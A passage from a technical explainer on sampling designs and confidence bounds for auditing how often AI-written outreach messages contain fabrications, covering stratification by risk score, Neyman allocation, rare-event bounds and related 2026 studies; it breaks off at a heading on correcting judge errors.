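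The samples are independent, so their variances add up:

variance of the total = Σ N_h² × (1 − n_h/N_h) × S_h² / n_h

Here S_h is the standard deviation of the outcome (1 for a fabrication, 0 otherwise) within the stratum, approximately √(p_h(1 − p_h)) for a fabrication rate of p_h. The factor in brackets is close to 1 unless the auditor reads a large part of the stratum. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai et al., 2026) uses the same formulas to estimate how often a language model answers correctly. Differences between strata don't contribute to the variance, so stratifying improves the estimate of the total most when it separates messages that are likely to be false from the rest.

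### Campaigns for reporting, risk for precision

Stratifying by campaign guarantees an estimate for each client or product. A client with 50,000 of the five million messages would have about ten messages in a simple random sample of 1,000, and could easily have only five. If the auditor makes the client's campaign a stratum and reads 100 of its messages, the client's estimate has a standard error of about 1 percentage point when the true rate is 1%. A small client needs about as many readings as a large one, because precision hardly depends on population size.

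Stratifying by campaign does little to improve the estimate of the overall total. Suppose that half the messages belong to a campaign with a fabrication rate of 0.2% and half to one with a rate of 0.6%. Although one rate is three times the other, stratifying by campaign and reading the same fraction of each campaign's messages would reduce the variance of the estimated total by only 0.1%, because nearly all the variation is between messages in the same campaign.

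A *risk score* is a number computed for each message before anyone reads it, and it should be higher where fabrication is more likely. Stratifying by risk score lets the auditor concentrate readings where fabrications are expected, which can make the estimated total much more precise. People outside the audit have little use for the results from individual strata, such as the fabrication rate among messages with a score above 0.7.

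### Signals of risk

The score has to exist for all five million messages, so it can use only what software can compute cheaply. Several signals qualify:

- A new prompt version. Nobody has had much time to notice its faults.
- An empty source field, particularly one that the template tells the model to use.
- A named customer, a quotation or a statistic in the text. These are specific claims that need support, and a customer who isn't on the company's list is more suspicious still.
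- A score from a *judge*, a language model that labels messages as fabricated or not and makes errors of its own.

The auditor can also put messages that drew complaints in a separate stratum and read a random sample of them.

The score doesn't have to be a probability. The auditor could give a message one point for each signal and call everything with two or more points high-risk. A poor cutoff makes the estimate less precise, but the estimate remains unbiased because the auditor samples at random on both sides of the cutoff. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a similar approach at Pinterest, which uses risk scores to guide the sampling for its daily estimates of rule-breaking content, but not to label content or decide what is eligible for the sample.

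How much a judge score helps probably varies. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) used two judge models to sort pairs of chatbot answers into ten strata within each existing group of tasks or opponents. They then sampled human verdicts in proportion to stratum size. Across eight comparisons, leaving out the score strata raised the mean squared error by 7% to 62%.

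### Crossing the two variables

An auditor who wants both benefits can make each combination of campaign and risk level, or *cell*, a stratum. To estimate the rate for a client's campaign, the auditor averages the rates in its cells, weighting each by the cell's share of the campaign's messages. Averaging the campaign rates, weighted by each campaign's share of the log, gives the overall rate.

The number of cells grows quickly. Twenty campaigns and five risk levels make 100 cells, so 1,000 readings would average ten per cell. Empty cells are harmless because they add nothing to the total, but if a cell contains messages and gets no readings, the auditor has no estimate for it. One reading is enough for an unbiased estimate but not for a standard error, and Liu and colleagues set two as their minimum. In one of their tests, with 100 labels and 40 strata, 30 of the strata received only two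 labels each. Halving the number of score levels lowered the error.

The usual remedy is to merge cells. Choi and colleagues combined neighbouring confidence levels until each stratum held at least 25 outputs. In an outreach audit, it makes sense to merge risk levels within a campaign but not to merge campaigns, because that would lose the separate figures for each client. Two risk levels are probably enough for most campaigns. The auditor should do this before reading anything, for the same reason that clusters have to be fixed in advance.

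Setting the cutoff separately in each campaign, for example at its riskiest tenth, also avoids empty cells because every campaign then has messages at both levels. But the riskiest tenth of a careful client's messages may be safer than the rest of a careless client's, so this method loses some of the information in the score.

### Equal, proportional and Neyman allocation

The auditor next has to divide the readings among the strata. *Equal allocation* gives each stratum the same number. *Proportional allocation* gives each stratum its share of the population, so a stratum with 2% of the messages gets 2% of the readings. *Neyman allocation*, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, minimises the variance of the total for a given number of readings n:

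n_h = n × N_h S_h / Σ N_k S_k

where the sum in the denominator runs over all strata. The formula follows from the variance. One more reading in stratum h reduces the variance by about N_h²S_h²/n_h². If this amount were larger in one stratum than in another, moving a reading there would help, so at the optimum it must be the same everywhere. That requires n_h to be proportional to N_h S_h.

In the invented example, suppose the risk score puts 100,000 messages in a high-risk stratum, including 16,200 of the bad template's 18,000 fabrications. The low-risk stratum has the other 4,900,000 messages, with 2,298 fabrications, of which 1,800 are from the bad template and 498 are all those from other templates. The fabrication rate is 16.2% in the high-risk stratum and 0.047% in the low-risk stratum.

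The standard deviation S is 0.368 in the high-risk stratum and 0.0217 in the low-risk one. Multiplying each by its stratum's size gives about 36,800 and 106,100, so the high-risk stratum gets 26% of the readings.

| Design, 1,000 readings | High-risk readings | Low-risk readings | Fabrications expected in the sample | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Simple random sample | about 20 | about 980 | 3.7 | 0.19 |
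| Proportional | 20 | 980 | 3.7 | 0.18 |
| Equal | 500 | 500 | 81 | 0.10 |
| Neyman | 258 | 742 | 42 | 0.09 |

A simple random sample would need about 4,500 readings to match the precision of Neyman allocation with 1,000. The Neyman sample also contains 42 fabrications on average, compared with four in a simple random sample of the same size, which gives the company more examples to learn from.

The low-risk stratum gets nearly three-quarters of the readings, though it contains only 12% of the fabrications, because it is 49 times as large as the high-risk stratum. A high-risk message is still 17 times as likely to be read, because its outcome is 17 times as variable. Each fabrication found among the 742 low-risk messages read adds 6,600 to the estimated total, compared with 388 for one found in the high-risk stratum. Reading fewer low-risk messages would make each of these rare finds count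 for even more.

The estimates are also skewed, which the standard error of 0.09 does not show. In about 71% of audits, the low-risk sample contains no fabrications and the estimate is around 16,200. In most of the others, it contains one and the estimate is around 22,800. A stratum whose sample contains no fabrications needs its own confidence bound, because the variance formula would give it an error of zero if the sample rate were used in place of the true rate.

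Equal allocation comes close to the optimum here, and proportional allocation is far from it, but this isn't a general rule. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026) gives a formula for the loss. If a_h is the share of readings that stratum h gets and a*_h is its share under Neyman allocation, the variance exceeds the minimum by a factor of

Σ (a*_h)² / a_h

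In the example, this is 1.23 for equal allocation and 3.9 for proportional allocation. Equal allocation is optimal when N_h S_h is the same in every stratum, and proportional allocation is optimal when S_h is the same in every stratum.

### An experiment with 200 labels

Choi and colleagues tested the three rules on a case where equal allocation did badly. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answer questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, and state how likely each answer was to be right. The correct answers were known, so they could simulate an auditor who checks only some of the model's answers. They sorted the model's answers into strata by stated confidence, drew samples without replacement and repeated each audit 5,000 times.

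The model's true accuracy was 80.54%. With 200 labels, the root mean squared error of the accuracy estimate was 4.56 percentage points under equal allocation, 2.46 under proportional allocation and 2.41 under Neyman allocation. A simple random sample of 200 would have an error of about 2.8 points, so equal allocation was worse than not stratifying.

This was because GPT-5.5 was confident about most of its answers, so a few strata held most of the population. Equal allocation put much of the sample in small strata that barely affected the total. The outreach example also has a small stratum, but its outcomes are 17 times as variable as those in the large one, which justifies the extra readings.

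The Neyman figure used the true variation in each stratum, which a real auditor wouldn't know, yet it improved on proportional allocation by only 0.05 points. Other work also finds modest gains when the outcome isn't rare. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) calculated that unequal sampling rates would save at most 12.9% of human reviews in a design with two strata, even when a judge predicted human ratings far better in one stratum than in the other. The large gain in the outreach example comes from the extreme difference in fabrication rates, so an auditor shouldn't expect it from every risk score.

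On a second test, which included images, all eight language models overstated their confidence on average, by up to 59.6 points. Yet the average estimate of GPT-5.5's accuracy stayed very close to the truth under all three rules. Overconfidence couldn't bias the estimate because stated confidence only determined which stratum an answer belonged to, and the estimate came from checked answers, weighted by stratum size. A risk score for outreach could likewise be wrong about the probability of fabrication and still be useful, as long as fabrications are more common at higher scores.

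### Guessing the rates

Neyman allocation requires the fabrication rates that the audit is meant to estimate. The auditor can guess them from an earlier audit, and moderate errors do little harm. Guesses of 50% for the high-risk stratum and 1 in 10,000 for the low-risk stratum are both badly off, but they allocate 505 readings to the first and 495 to the second, and the standard error is still 0.10. Underestimating the low-risk rate too far is more dangerous. A guess of 1 in a million would give that stratum only 89 of the 1,000 readings and raise the standard error to 0.23, which is worse than for a simple random sample.

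The alternative is to estimate each S_h from a pilot. In the design Choi and colleagues describe, auditors read ten items per stratum, calculate the estimates and allocate the remaining budget accordingly. To prevent an estimate of zero when all ten outcomes are the same, they add half an item to both the fabricated and non-fabricated counts. Zero fabrications in ten then becomes 0.5 in 11, or 4.5%.

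This works poorly for rare fabrications. Ten low-risk messages would almost certainly contain none, and the adjusted estimate of 4.5% is nearly 100 times the true rate. If the high-risk pilot found two fabrications, the auditor would allocate 39 of the other 980 readings to the high-risk stratum and 941 to the low-risk stratum. The standard error would be about 0.14, which is better than a simple random sample but worse than splitting the readings equally. Leaving out the adjustment would be even worse, because the low-risk stratum would get no further readings.

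Pooling the pilot readings with the second stage can bias the final estimate, because the pilot results decided how many more messages the auditor read. Choi and colleagues avoid this by counting the pilot fabrications as known and applying the second-stage rate only to the messages outside the pilot. In a large log, the pilot therefore contributes almost nothing to the estimate, even though a pilot of 200 readings uses a fifth of the budget. *TS-Neyman* (2026) proposes adjusting the allocation repeatedly as results come in. Using the previous quarter's rates seems simpler for a company that audits every quarter.

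### When the score misses the fault

A sensible-looking risk score can still miss the main problem. Suppose the bad template contains the sentence "most dentists in your city already use us", which a sales manager typed in two years ago. The prompt version is old, every field is full, and the text contains no customer names or numbers. If the judge also rates the sentence as plausible, all 18,000 fabrications end up in the low-risk stratum. The high-risk stratum still has 100,000 messages, but at the background rate of 1 in 10,000, only about ten contain a fabrication.

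The allocation of 258 and 742 now has a standard error of 0.22 percentage points, compared with 0.19 for a simple random sample. Equal allocation raises it to 0.27, and putting 900 readings into the high-risk stratum raises it to 0.60, far larger than the rate itself. Proportional allocation keeps it at 0.19, so a useless score does no harm if the auditor uses it only to form strata. Liu and colleagues likewise found that shuffling the scores at random removed the benefit of stratifying but left the error about what it would have been without score strata.

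They also tested using judge scores to set the allocation. On 19 question-answering systems, they used the scores to predict where human verdicts would vary and gave those strata more labels. Compared with proportional allocation, this lowered the mean squared error for 13 systems, by up to 49.5%, and raised it for others, by up to 71.7%. In one of the failures, the judge's scores rated answers in the top stratum as almost certain to be supported by their cited sources, which cut that stratum's share from 25 labels to five. People found support for only 77% of those answers.

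*REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) addresses the same problem in audits of language model fine-tuning. A client pays a provider to fine-tune a model and wants to check that the provider carried out every training step. The auditor can repeat a step and compare the result, but repeating all of them would take a lot of computation. The system ranks the steps by how unusual the provider's records look, uses about 80% of the checks on the top 15%, and draws the rest at random from the remaining steps.

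In a simulation with 200 training steps, they calculated how many checks would give at least a 90% chance of hitting a tampered step:

| Tampered steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Uniform sampling | 180 | 137 | 107 | 74 | 41 | 21 |
| Preferential, tampering visible in the records | 33 | 24 | 19 | 13 | 7 | 3 |
| Preferential, no trace in the records | 183 | 146 | 121 | 92 | 65 | 48 |

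Preferential sampling needed less than a fifth as many checks as uniform sampling when the tampering left a trace. Without a trace, it always needed more checks than uniform sampling, and more than twice as many with 20 tampered steps. The difference is small for a single tampered step only because both methods then have to check nearly everything.

Real training runs gave similar results. When the provider used four times the agreed learning rate in five of 100 steps, the ranking put two of those steps in its top group, and the auditor needed 12 checks instead of 37. When the provider skipped five updates, the top group contained none of them, and the auditor needed 46 checks instead of 37. Xia and colleagues calculated these numbers knowing where the tampering was, which an auditor wouldn't know. They also aimed to find at least one fault, whereas an outreach auditor usually wants to estimate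 a total as well. But both tasks are harder when most of the checks go where there is no fault.

### Why every stratum must keep some readings

In the favourable version of the example, skipping the low-risk stratum would give a smaller typical error than Neyman allocation. With all 1,000 readings in the high-risk stratum, the estimate would average 16,200, which is 2,298 too low, but it would vary by only about 1,200 from audit to audit.

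But the auditor couldn't know this. If the score missed the bad template, the same design would produce an estimate of about ten fabrications when the true total is 18,498, and nearly every audit would find nothing. The readings contain no information about the low-risk stratum, so the auditor can't distinguish a log with 2,298 fabrications there from one with 18,488 or even 4,900,000.

The estimate is unbiased for every possible log only if every stratum has a positive sampling rate. On average, a stratum with at least one random reading contributes its true number of fabrications, N_h p_h. A stratum with no readings contributes zero, which makes the estimate too low by N_h p_h, and the sample can't show how large this error is. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove the converse in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*: any allocation with at least one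 label per stratum gives an unbiased estimate. They also add a constant to each stratum's estimated standard deviation so that a stratum that looks perfectly safe still gets labels.

A positive sampling rate in every stratum prevents bias, but a very low rate leaves a large variance because n_h is in the denominator. Allocating a fixed share g of the readings proportionally and the rest according to the risk score can limit this variance. Each stratum then gets at least g times as many readings as it would under proportional allocation, so the variance is at most 1/g times as large.

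With g at three-quarters, the proportional part of 1,000 readings is 15 high-risk and 735 low-risk messages. Adding the other 250 to the high-risk stratum gives 265 and 735, close to the Neyman allocation. The standard error is again 0.09 if the score works. If the score misses the bad template completely, the standard error is 0.22, about 15% higher than for a simple random sample.

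## Confidence bounds when fabrications are rare or absent from the sample

In about 71% of audits with the stratified design, none of the 742 messages sampled from the low-risk stratum contains a fabrication. The auditor then estimates a rate of zero for that stratum, with a standard error of zero, although 2,298 of its messages contain fabrications. To show how high the true rate could plausibly be, the auditor can compute an *upper confidence bound* from the sample. This value is at or above the true rate in at least a stated share of repeated audits, here 95%.

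### The bound from a clean sample

If the true rate is p, each message in a simple random sample is clean with probability 1 − p, and all n are clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher the rate, the less likely a clean sample is. The bound is the rate at which only 5% of samples would be clean:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 1,000 this gives 0.30%, or about 15,000 of the five million messages.

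Taking natural logarithms gives a shortcut. The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p when p is small, so p is about 3/n. This is the *rule of three*, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out in the 1983 medical paper *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommend it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication. For 30 patients, the rule gives 10% and the exact formula gives 9.5%.

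The bound will sometimes be too low. In the invented log, the true rate is 0.37%, but about 2.5% of simple random samples of 1,000 contain no fabrications. An auditor who draws one of these samples reports a bound of 0.30% and cannot tell from the sample that it is too low.

Even if an upper bound of 15,000 fabricated messages is correct, the log could still contain serious faults. One template could have fabrications in 14,000 of its 20,000 messages (70%), and a sample of 1,000 messages from the log would miss them all about 6% of the time. The log could instead contain 29 small templates with fabrications in every message, for a total of 14,500.

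To show with 95% confidence that the fabrication rate is at most 1 in 10,000, an auditor has to read 29,956 messages and find no fabrications, which takes about 500 hours at a minute each. That bound still allows 500 fabrications, enough for every message from one small template to be false. A sample of that size also probably won't be free of fabrications. If the rate is 1 in 10,000, as it is outside the bad template, the sample will contain three fabrications on average and none only 5% of the time. Even at 1 in 100,000, it will contain none only 74% of the time. The auditor has to fix the number of readings in advance, because stopping when the results look good can invalidate the 95% confidence level.

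### When the sample contains a few fabrications

The *Clopper-Pearson* bound extends the same reasoning to any count. If the auditor finds x fabrications, the bound is the rate at which a sample would contain x or fewer only 5% of the time:

Σ C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n−k) = 0.05, summed over k from 0 to x

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k messages from n. Software finds p as the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters x + 1 and n − x. With x = 0 the equation reduces to the one for a clean sample. Published two-sided intervals usually leave 2.5% at each end, which raises the upper limit for a clean sample of 1,000 from 0.30% to 0.37%.

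The normal approximation instead adds 1.645 standard errors to the sample rate. For a simple random sample of 1,000:

| Fabrications found | Clopper-Pearson bound | In messages | Normal approximation |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.30% | 15,000 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.47% | 23,700 | 0.26% |
| 2 | 0.63% | 31,400 | 0.43% |
| 4 | 0.91% | 45,700 | 0.73% |
| 10 | 1.69% | 84,500 | 1.52% |

The normal upper bound after one fabrication is lower than the exact (Clopper-Pearson) upper bound after none. In the invented log, the normal bound falls below the true rate whenever the sample contains fewer than two fabrications, which happens in 12% of audits instead of the nominal 5%. The Clopper-Pearson bound falls below the true rate only when the sample contains no fabrications, which happens in 2.5% of audits.

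A common rule allows the normal approximation if the expected number of finds, np, is at least 5, though some authors require 10. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, that means at least 50,000 readings. McGrath and Burke (2023), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, show that with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 and a sample of about 600, where np is about 0.6, the normal 95% interval contains the true rate only 45% of the time. This is mainly because more than half of the samples contain no events and give an interval of zero width. At a rate of 1 in 10,000 and the same sample size, the interval contains the true rate 6% of the time.

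An auditor who doesn't know p can't check the rule directly. Bai and Lam (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators*, point out that substituting the observed count is circular, since it assumes the count is already close to its expected value. They also find that Wilson's interval, a popular refinement of the normal interval, can fall short of its stated confidence level, while the Clopper-Pearson interval never does.

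Because counts are whole numbers, the exact method usually can't hit 5% precisely and errs on the safe side. McGrath and Burke calculate that it needs about 40% more readings than the normal formula to estimate a rate to within 40% of its value. The extra reading seems worthwhile when the sample contains only a handful of fabrications.

### What a clean test proves

A company might also test a new template before launch by generating 520 messages and find no fabrications. The upper bound on the fabrication rate is then 0.57%. But the company may instead want to know, for example, whether its latest edit halved the rate from 0.1% to 0.05%.

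Kaur's July 2026 analysis shows that a clean result from 520 messages barely helps distinguish a fabrication rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. A sample of that size would contain no fabrications 59% of the time at the higher rate and 77% of the time at the lower. The ratio of these probabilities is 0.77, so someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should now give the higher one a probability of 44%, down from 50%.

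The same test separates higher rates much better. A clean result is about 14 times as likely at a rate of 0.5% as at 1%. Whether 520 messages are enough therefore depends on the rates being compared. Kaur rejects the view that such tests are close to worthless.

When both candidate rates are low, finding one fabrication is stronger evidence about which rate is correct than finding none. If the candidates are 0.1% and 0.05%, and are equally likely beforehand, one fabrication in a sample of 520 raises the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 61%. If they are 1% and 0.5%, the same result favours the lower rate, because the higher one would usually have produced several fabrications.

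Kaur sets the required evidence by comparing how bad each error would be. Suppose releasing a faulty template is 100 times as bad as delaying a sound one, and the higher and lower fabrication rates are equally likely at the start. A clean sample then has to be 100 times as likely at the lower rate as at the higher one. That takes 9,204 clean messages when the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, and 92,097 when they are 0.01% and 0.005%.

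These numbers assume independent trials, and they apply only to messages like those in the test. For example, if the company tests only with records that have every field filled in, it will never see the model invent a customer to fill a blank, however many messages it generates. Drawing the test records at random from the real contact list would fix this. An auditor who samples the send log avoids this problem for messages already sent.

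### Clean samples from several strata

Suppose now that the auditor reads 258 high-risk and 742 low-risk messages and finds no fabrications. Based on the 742 low-risk readings alone, the upper confidence bound on the fabrication rate in that stratum is 0.40%, or about 19,700 of its 4,900,000 messages.

That is also the bound for the whole log, the largest number of fabrications that would still give a clean sample 5% of the time. Each reading in the low-risk stratum stands for about 6,600 messages, compared with 388 in the high-risk stratum. Fabrications are therefore easiest to miss in the low-risk stratum, so the worst case has all of them there.

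In general, when every reading is clean, the total is at most about three times the largest number of messages that any one reading represents. The exact figures for the earlier designs are:

| Design, with every reading clean | Readings | Most messages per reading | Upper bound on fabrications |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Simple random sample | 1,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Two risk strata, 258 and 742 | 1,000 | 6,604 | 19,700 |
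| Simple random sample | 2,110 | 2,370 | 7,100 |
| One reading per template | 2,110 | 200,000 | 518,000 |
| Simple random sample | 4,000 | 1,250 | 3,700 |
| One per small template, the rest in proportion to sends | 4,000 | 2,000 | 6,000 |

Reading one message per template is by far the worst design, because a single clean message provides little evidence about the other 199,999 from a large template, and there are ten large templates. Reading more messages from the large and medium templates removes most of the problem, as the last row shows.

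The stratified design halved the standard error when the risk score worked, but it gives a weaker bound than a simple random sample when the sample contains no fabrications. An auditor who expects to find none, and mainly needs a low upper bound, should allocate the readings in proportion to stratum size.

### Sharing out the error probability

If some strata contain fabrications and others don't, the auditor can simply calculate a bound for each stratum and add them up. Two 95% bounds could each fail 5% of the time, so their sum would be guaranteed to hold only 90% of the time. The auditor therefore divides the 5% between the strata, for example 2.5% each for two strata.

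The earlier audit found 42 fabrications among the 258 high-risk messages and none among the 742 low-risk ones. The upper bounds for the two strata are 21,400 and 24,300, or 45,700 in total, compared with an estimate of 16,300. More than half of the total bound comes from the stratum where the auditor found nothing. A simple random sample of 1,000 with four fabrications gives the same bound, so the stratified design's smaller standard error does not tighten the bound here.

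The shares don't have to be equal. Giving 4.5% to the low-risk stratum and 0.5% to the other lowers the total to about 43,400. The auditor has to choose the shares before reading the sample, since choosing the best-looking split afterwards would weaken the guarantee.

Adding up separate bounds becomes very wasteful when there are many strata. Suppose 20 campaigns each send 250,000 messages, and an auditor reads 50 from each without finding a fabrication. Each campaign then has a 95% upper bound of about 14,500 fabricated messages, and the 20 bounds add up to 291,000. Dividing the 5% among the campaigns raises the sum to 565,000, while pooling all 1,000 readings gives a bound of 15,000 for the total. The sums are so high because they assume that every campaign is close to its worst case at once. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* makes the same criticism of the rule of three,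 which becomes more pessimistic when people combine several results. The individual bounds are suitable for reporting to each client, but not for adding up.

No confidence interval method is obviously best when there are only a few fabrications and the strata are large and unequal. *Confidence intervals for weighted proportions* compares five methods by simulation and warns that those based on the normal approximation may be inadequate.

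A bound is also a poor input for a budget. If a finance department multiplies 15,000 by the cost of an apology, it gets a bad-case figure well above what the company should expect to pay. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue that using upper bounds in later calculations out of caution can backfire. They recommend a Bayesian calculation that starts from what people already know, such as the rates in previous quarters. When the sample is clean, the result depends heavily on the starting assumption. After 1,000 clean readings, a uniform prior gives an expected total of about 5,000 fabrications and Jeffreys' prior gives about 2,500, although both are standard "neutral" assumptions.

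### Korn-Graubard intervals for clustered samples

If the auditor drew templates first and then messages within them, the readings are not independent and the Clopper-Pearson bound is too low. Korn and Graubard's *Confidence intervals for proportions with small expected number of positive counts* (1998) proposes adapting the Clopper-Pearson formula to surveys by replacing the number of readings with the effective sample size, and the number of fabrications with the effective sample size multiplied by the sample rate.

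In the earlier example with 100 templates and 10 messages from each, the effective sample size was 122. If 20 of the 1,000 messages contain a fabrication, the effective count is 2% of 122, or 2.44. The ordinary bound is 2.9% and the Korn-Graubard bound is 5.6%. A further correction for small numbers of clusters reduces the effective sample size by about a quarter with ten templates, but makes little difference with 100.

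Kaur warns against this substitution. The beta distribution accepts fractions, so the calculation works, but the result is no longer exact. Korn and Graubard supported the method with limited simulations. The CDC, the US public-health agency, uses it to judge published percentages and says it performs well near zero and is generally conservative.

That experience may not carry over to every audit. *Confidence intervals for proportions estimated from complex sample designs* discusses a 1999 gambling survey in New Zealand with small clusters and very uneven weights. The survey's analysts worried that Korn and Graubard had tested a very different design. The same doubt applies to an audit with one reading per template, where some readings represent 400 times as many messages as others.

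A clean sample poses a more basic difficulty because it contains no information about how fabrications cluster. Under US National Center for Health Statistics rules, described in slides published by the FCSM, a federal committee on statistical methods, analysts use the actual sample size when there are no events and flag the estimate for review by a statistician. In the example, this treats the 1,000 messages as independent and gives a bound of 0.30%, whereas the effective sample size of 122 gives 2.4%. An outreach auditor should take the correlation from an earlier audit or assume that each template is either entirely false or entirely sound. Under that assumption, the sample counts as 100 clean templates and the bound is 3.0%.

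### The Stringer bound

Financial auditors faced the problem of error-free samples decades ago. According to the National Academies, an accountant named Stringer thought that all error-free samples should lead to the same conclusion, but the normal approximation did not guarantee this. He and Frederick Stephan of Princeton developed a method for his firm that still worked when every item in the sample was correct.

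In an example from Hendriks and colleagues (2004), an auditor samples 100 euros from a €1 million account and can tolerate a total error of €40,000. Each sampled euro represents €10,000. If the sample contains no errors, the bound on total error is three times that, or €30,000, and the account passes. One error raises the multiplier to 4.75 and the bound to €47,500, so the account fails.

But an invoice can be partly wrong. Auditors call the wrong share of an item its *tainting*, and the *Stringer bound* counts each error in proportion:

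bound = p_0 + Σ (p_j − p_(j−1)) z_j

Here p_j is the Clopper-Pearson bound for j errors, and z_j is the jth largest tainting in the sample. If the one faulty invoice in the example overstates its amount by 20%, the multiplier is 3.00 + 0.2 × 1.75, or 3.35, so the bound is €33,500 and the account passes.

A message either contains a fabrication or doesn't, so for a simple random sample of messages the Stringer bound equals Clopper-Pearson. It becomes useful when the auditor draws templates in proportion to sends and reads several messages from each. The share of those messages with a fabrication then serves as the tainting. With 100 draws and 21 messages per draw:

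| Result | Stringer bound | In messages |
|---|---:|---:|
| Every message clean | 2.95% | 148,000 |
| One template with 1 fabrication in 21 | 3.03% | 152,000 |
| One template with 19 fabrications in 21 | 4.49% | 225,000 |

These bounds are very large for 2,100 readings because the method treats the readings as 100 independent draws. That is reasonable if most templates are either entirely false or entirely sound, but far too conservative if fabrications are spread thinly across all templates.

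According to another National Academies passage, this type of bound assumes that all errors are overstatements and that none exceeds the recorded amount. Outreach meets both assumptions automatically, since a template used for 500 messages adds between 0 and 500 fabrications. *Bounds for monetary-unit sampling in auditing*, by Berger, Chiodini and Zenga, describes the Stringer bound as widely used but too conservative, and proposes a tighter method. An overly conservative bound leads auditors to reject acceptable accounts or to read more than they need to.

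### Templates that never appeared in the sample

A simple random sample of 1,000 usually misses about 1,800 of the small templates. If the log has no template identifiers, the auditor can't look up how large the missing ones are. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues study the *maximum unseen probability*, the population share of the largest category missing from a sample, in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026). They developed their bounds with ecology and genetics in mind. In cancer data, for example, they bound how common any mutation missing from the sampled patients could be.

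For a known number of categories M, a simple version adapts the rule of three. Each category gets an equal share of the 5%, and the bound becomes

log(M / 0.05) / n

With 2,110 templates and 1,000 readings, this is 1.07%, so with 95% confidence no missing template has more than about 53,000 messages.

The auditor may not know M. Colombi and colleagues prove that with an unlimited number of categories no useful bound can depend on the sample size alone, unless something limits the sum of their shares. For templates something does, because every message comes from exactly one and the shares add up to 1. Painsky's *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) covers this case. For n readings the bound is the smallest value, over r > 1, of

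( q^(r−1) × (1 − q)^n / 0.05 )^(1/r), with q = (r − 1)/(n + r − 1)

For 1,000 readings, the best r is about 9 and the bound is 0.78%, or 39,000 messages. This bound is lower than the first and doesn't require a count of templates. It is also close to the best possible, because in a log made up entirely of templates with 39,000 messages each, a sample of 1,000 would miss at least one template nearly 5% of the time.

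The same formula can set the sample size. Reading about 2,130 messages lowers the bound to 0.4%, so the auditor can be 95% confident of having read at least one message from every template with more than 20,000 messages. Messages that a clustering program wrongly splits off as tiny templates don't affect the calculation.

Reading one message from a template often won't reveal its fault. If 3% of a template's messages contain fabrications, a single sampled message will usually be clean. To account for this, the auditor can define the categories as "fabrications from template A", "fabrications from template B" and so on, with all clean messages in one further category. The bound is then 39,000 fabrications for each template in which none were detected. For a completely clean sample, the ordinary bound is better because it limits the total across all templates to 15,000.

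The rule of three can fail badly if it is applied after removing every template caught fabricating. If all 2,000 small templates were false in every message, a sample of 1,000 would catch about 190 of them. The remaining 800 or so readings would be clean by construction and give a bound of about 0.4%, although about 900,000 false messages would still be in the log. Colombi and colleagues warn against a similar shortcut, which corrects only for the categories that happen not to appear.

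### Estimating a prompt's rate from the model

All these methods need about 3/p readings to be informative about a rate of p. *Amplification* avoids this by making the model fail more often, measuring that higher rate, and using it to estimate the original one.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, published such a method in October 2026. It needs two versions of a model, for example one before and one after training meant to make a fault rarer. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. Training changes those probabilities, and ALE reverses the change:

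log p_α = log p_before + α × (log p_before − log p_after) − log Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting α to −1 gives the trained model, and 0 gives the model before training. Larger values push the model further away from what the training taught it, so the fault becomes more common.

In the main example, the open model Qwen3-8B completes a line of code that compares two secret tokens. A plain comparison can leak information through its running time, and training taught the model to use a safe function instead. A sample of two thousand outputs per model usually contains no failures, and counting enough failures directly took a few hundred thousand outputs. At α = 4.5, the model failed in 124 of 1,024 outputs.

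ALE finds a suitable α by measuring how far the model's outputs have drifted from those of the original, which requires no labels. It then labels a single batch of outputs. The share of failures gives the failure rate at that α, and the token probabilities of the failing outputs show how quickly the rate changes with α. ALE assumes that the logarithm of the rate is linear in α and extends the line back to the models the company wants to know about.

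The estimated rate is sensitive to the slope of that line. If the natural logarithm of the rate fell by 1.5 for each unit of α, a rate of 12.1% at α = 4.5 would become about 1 in 32,000 at α = −1. A slope 10% steeper would give about 1 in 72,000.

Across 41 targets with rates as low as a few in 100,000, 37 estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements. That is impressive for about 1,000 labels per batch, though one estimate was about an eighth of the measured rate and another was five times too high. Reichherzer and colleagues tested only Qwen3-8B, with fixed prompts and short pieces of code, so how well the method would work for sales emails is an open question. The method also doesn't provide a confidence bound, since nothing guarantees how often its estimates will be too low.

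Few outreach companies could run ALE today. It requires the full token probabilities from both versions of the model, which companies that rent a model through an online service usually can't get. It also requires a training change that affects the fault being measured. A company that trained an open model not to invent customers would be better placed to use ALE, and could check whether a prompt's fabrication rate is nearer 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000.

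Even then, ALE would estimate how often the model fabricates when given a prompt, not how many fabrications were in the messages that went out. Those messages may have come from an earlier version of the prompt or a different model. If a sales manager typed the false sentence into the fixed text, the estimate could be close to zero even though every recipient got the false claim, because the model never generated it.

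## Correcting for mistakes by the automated judge

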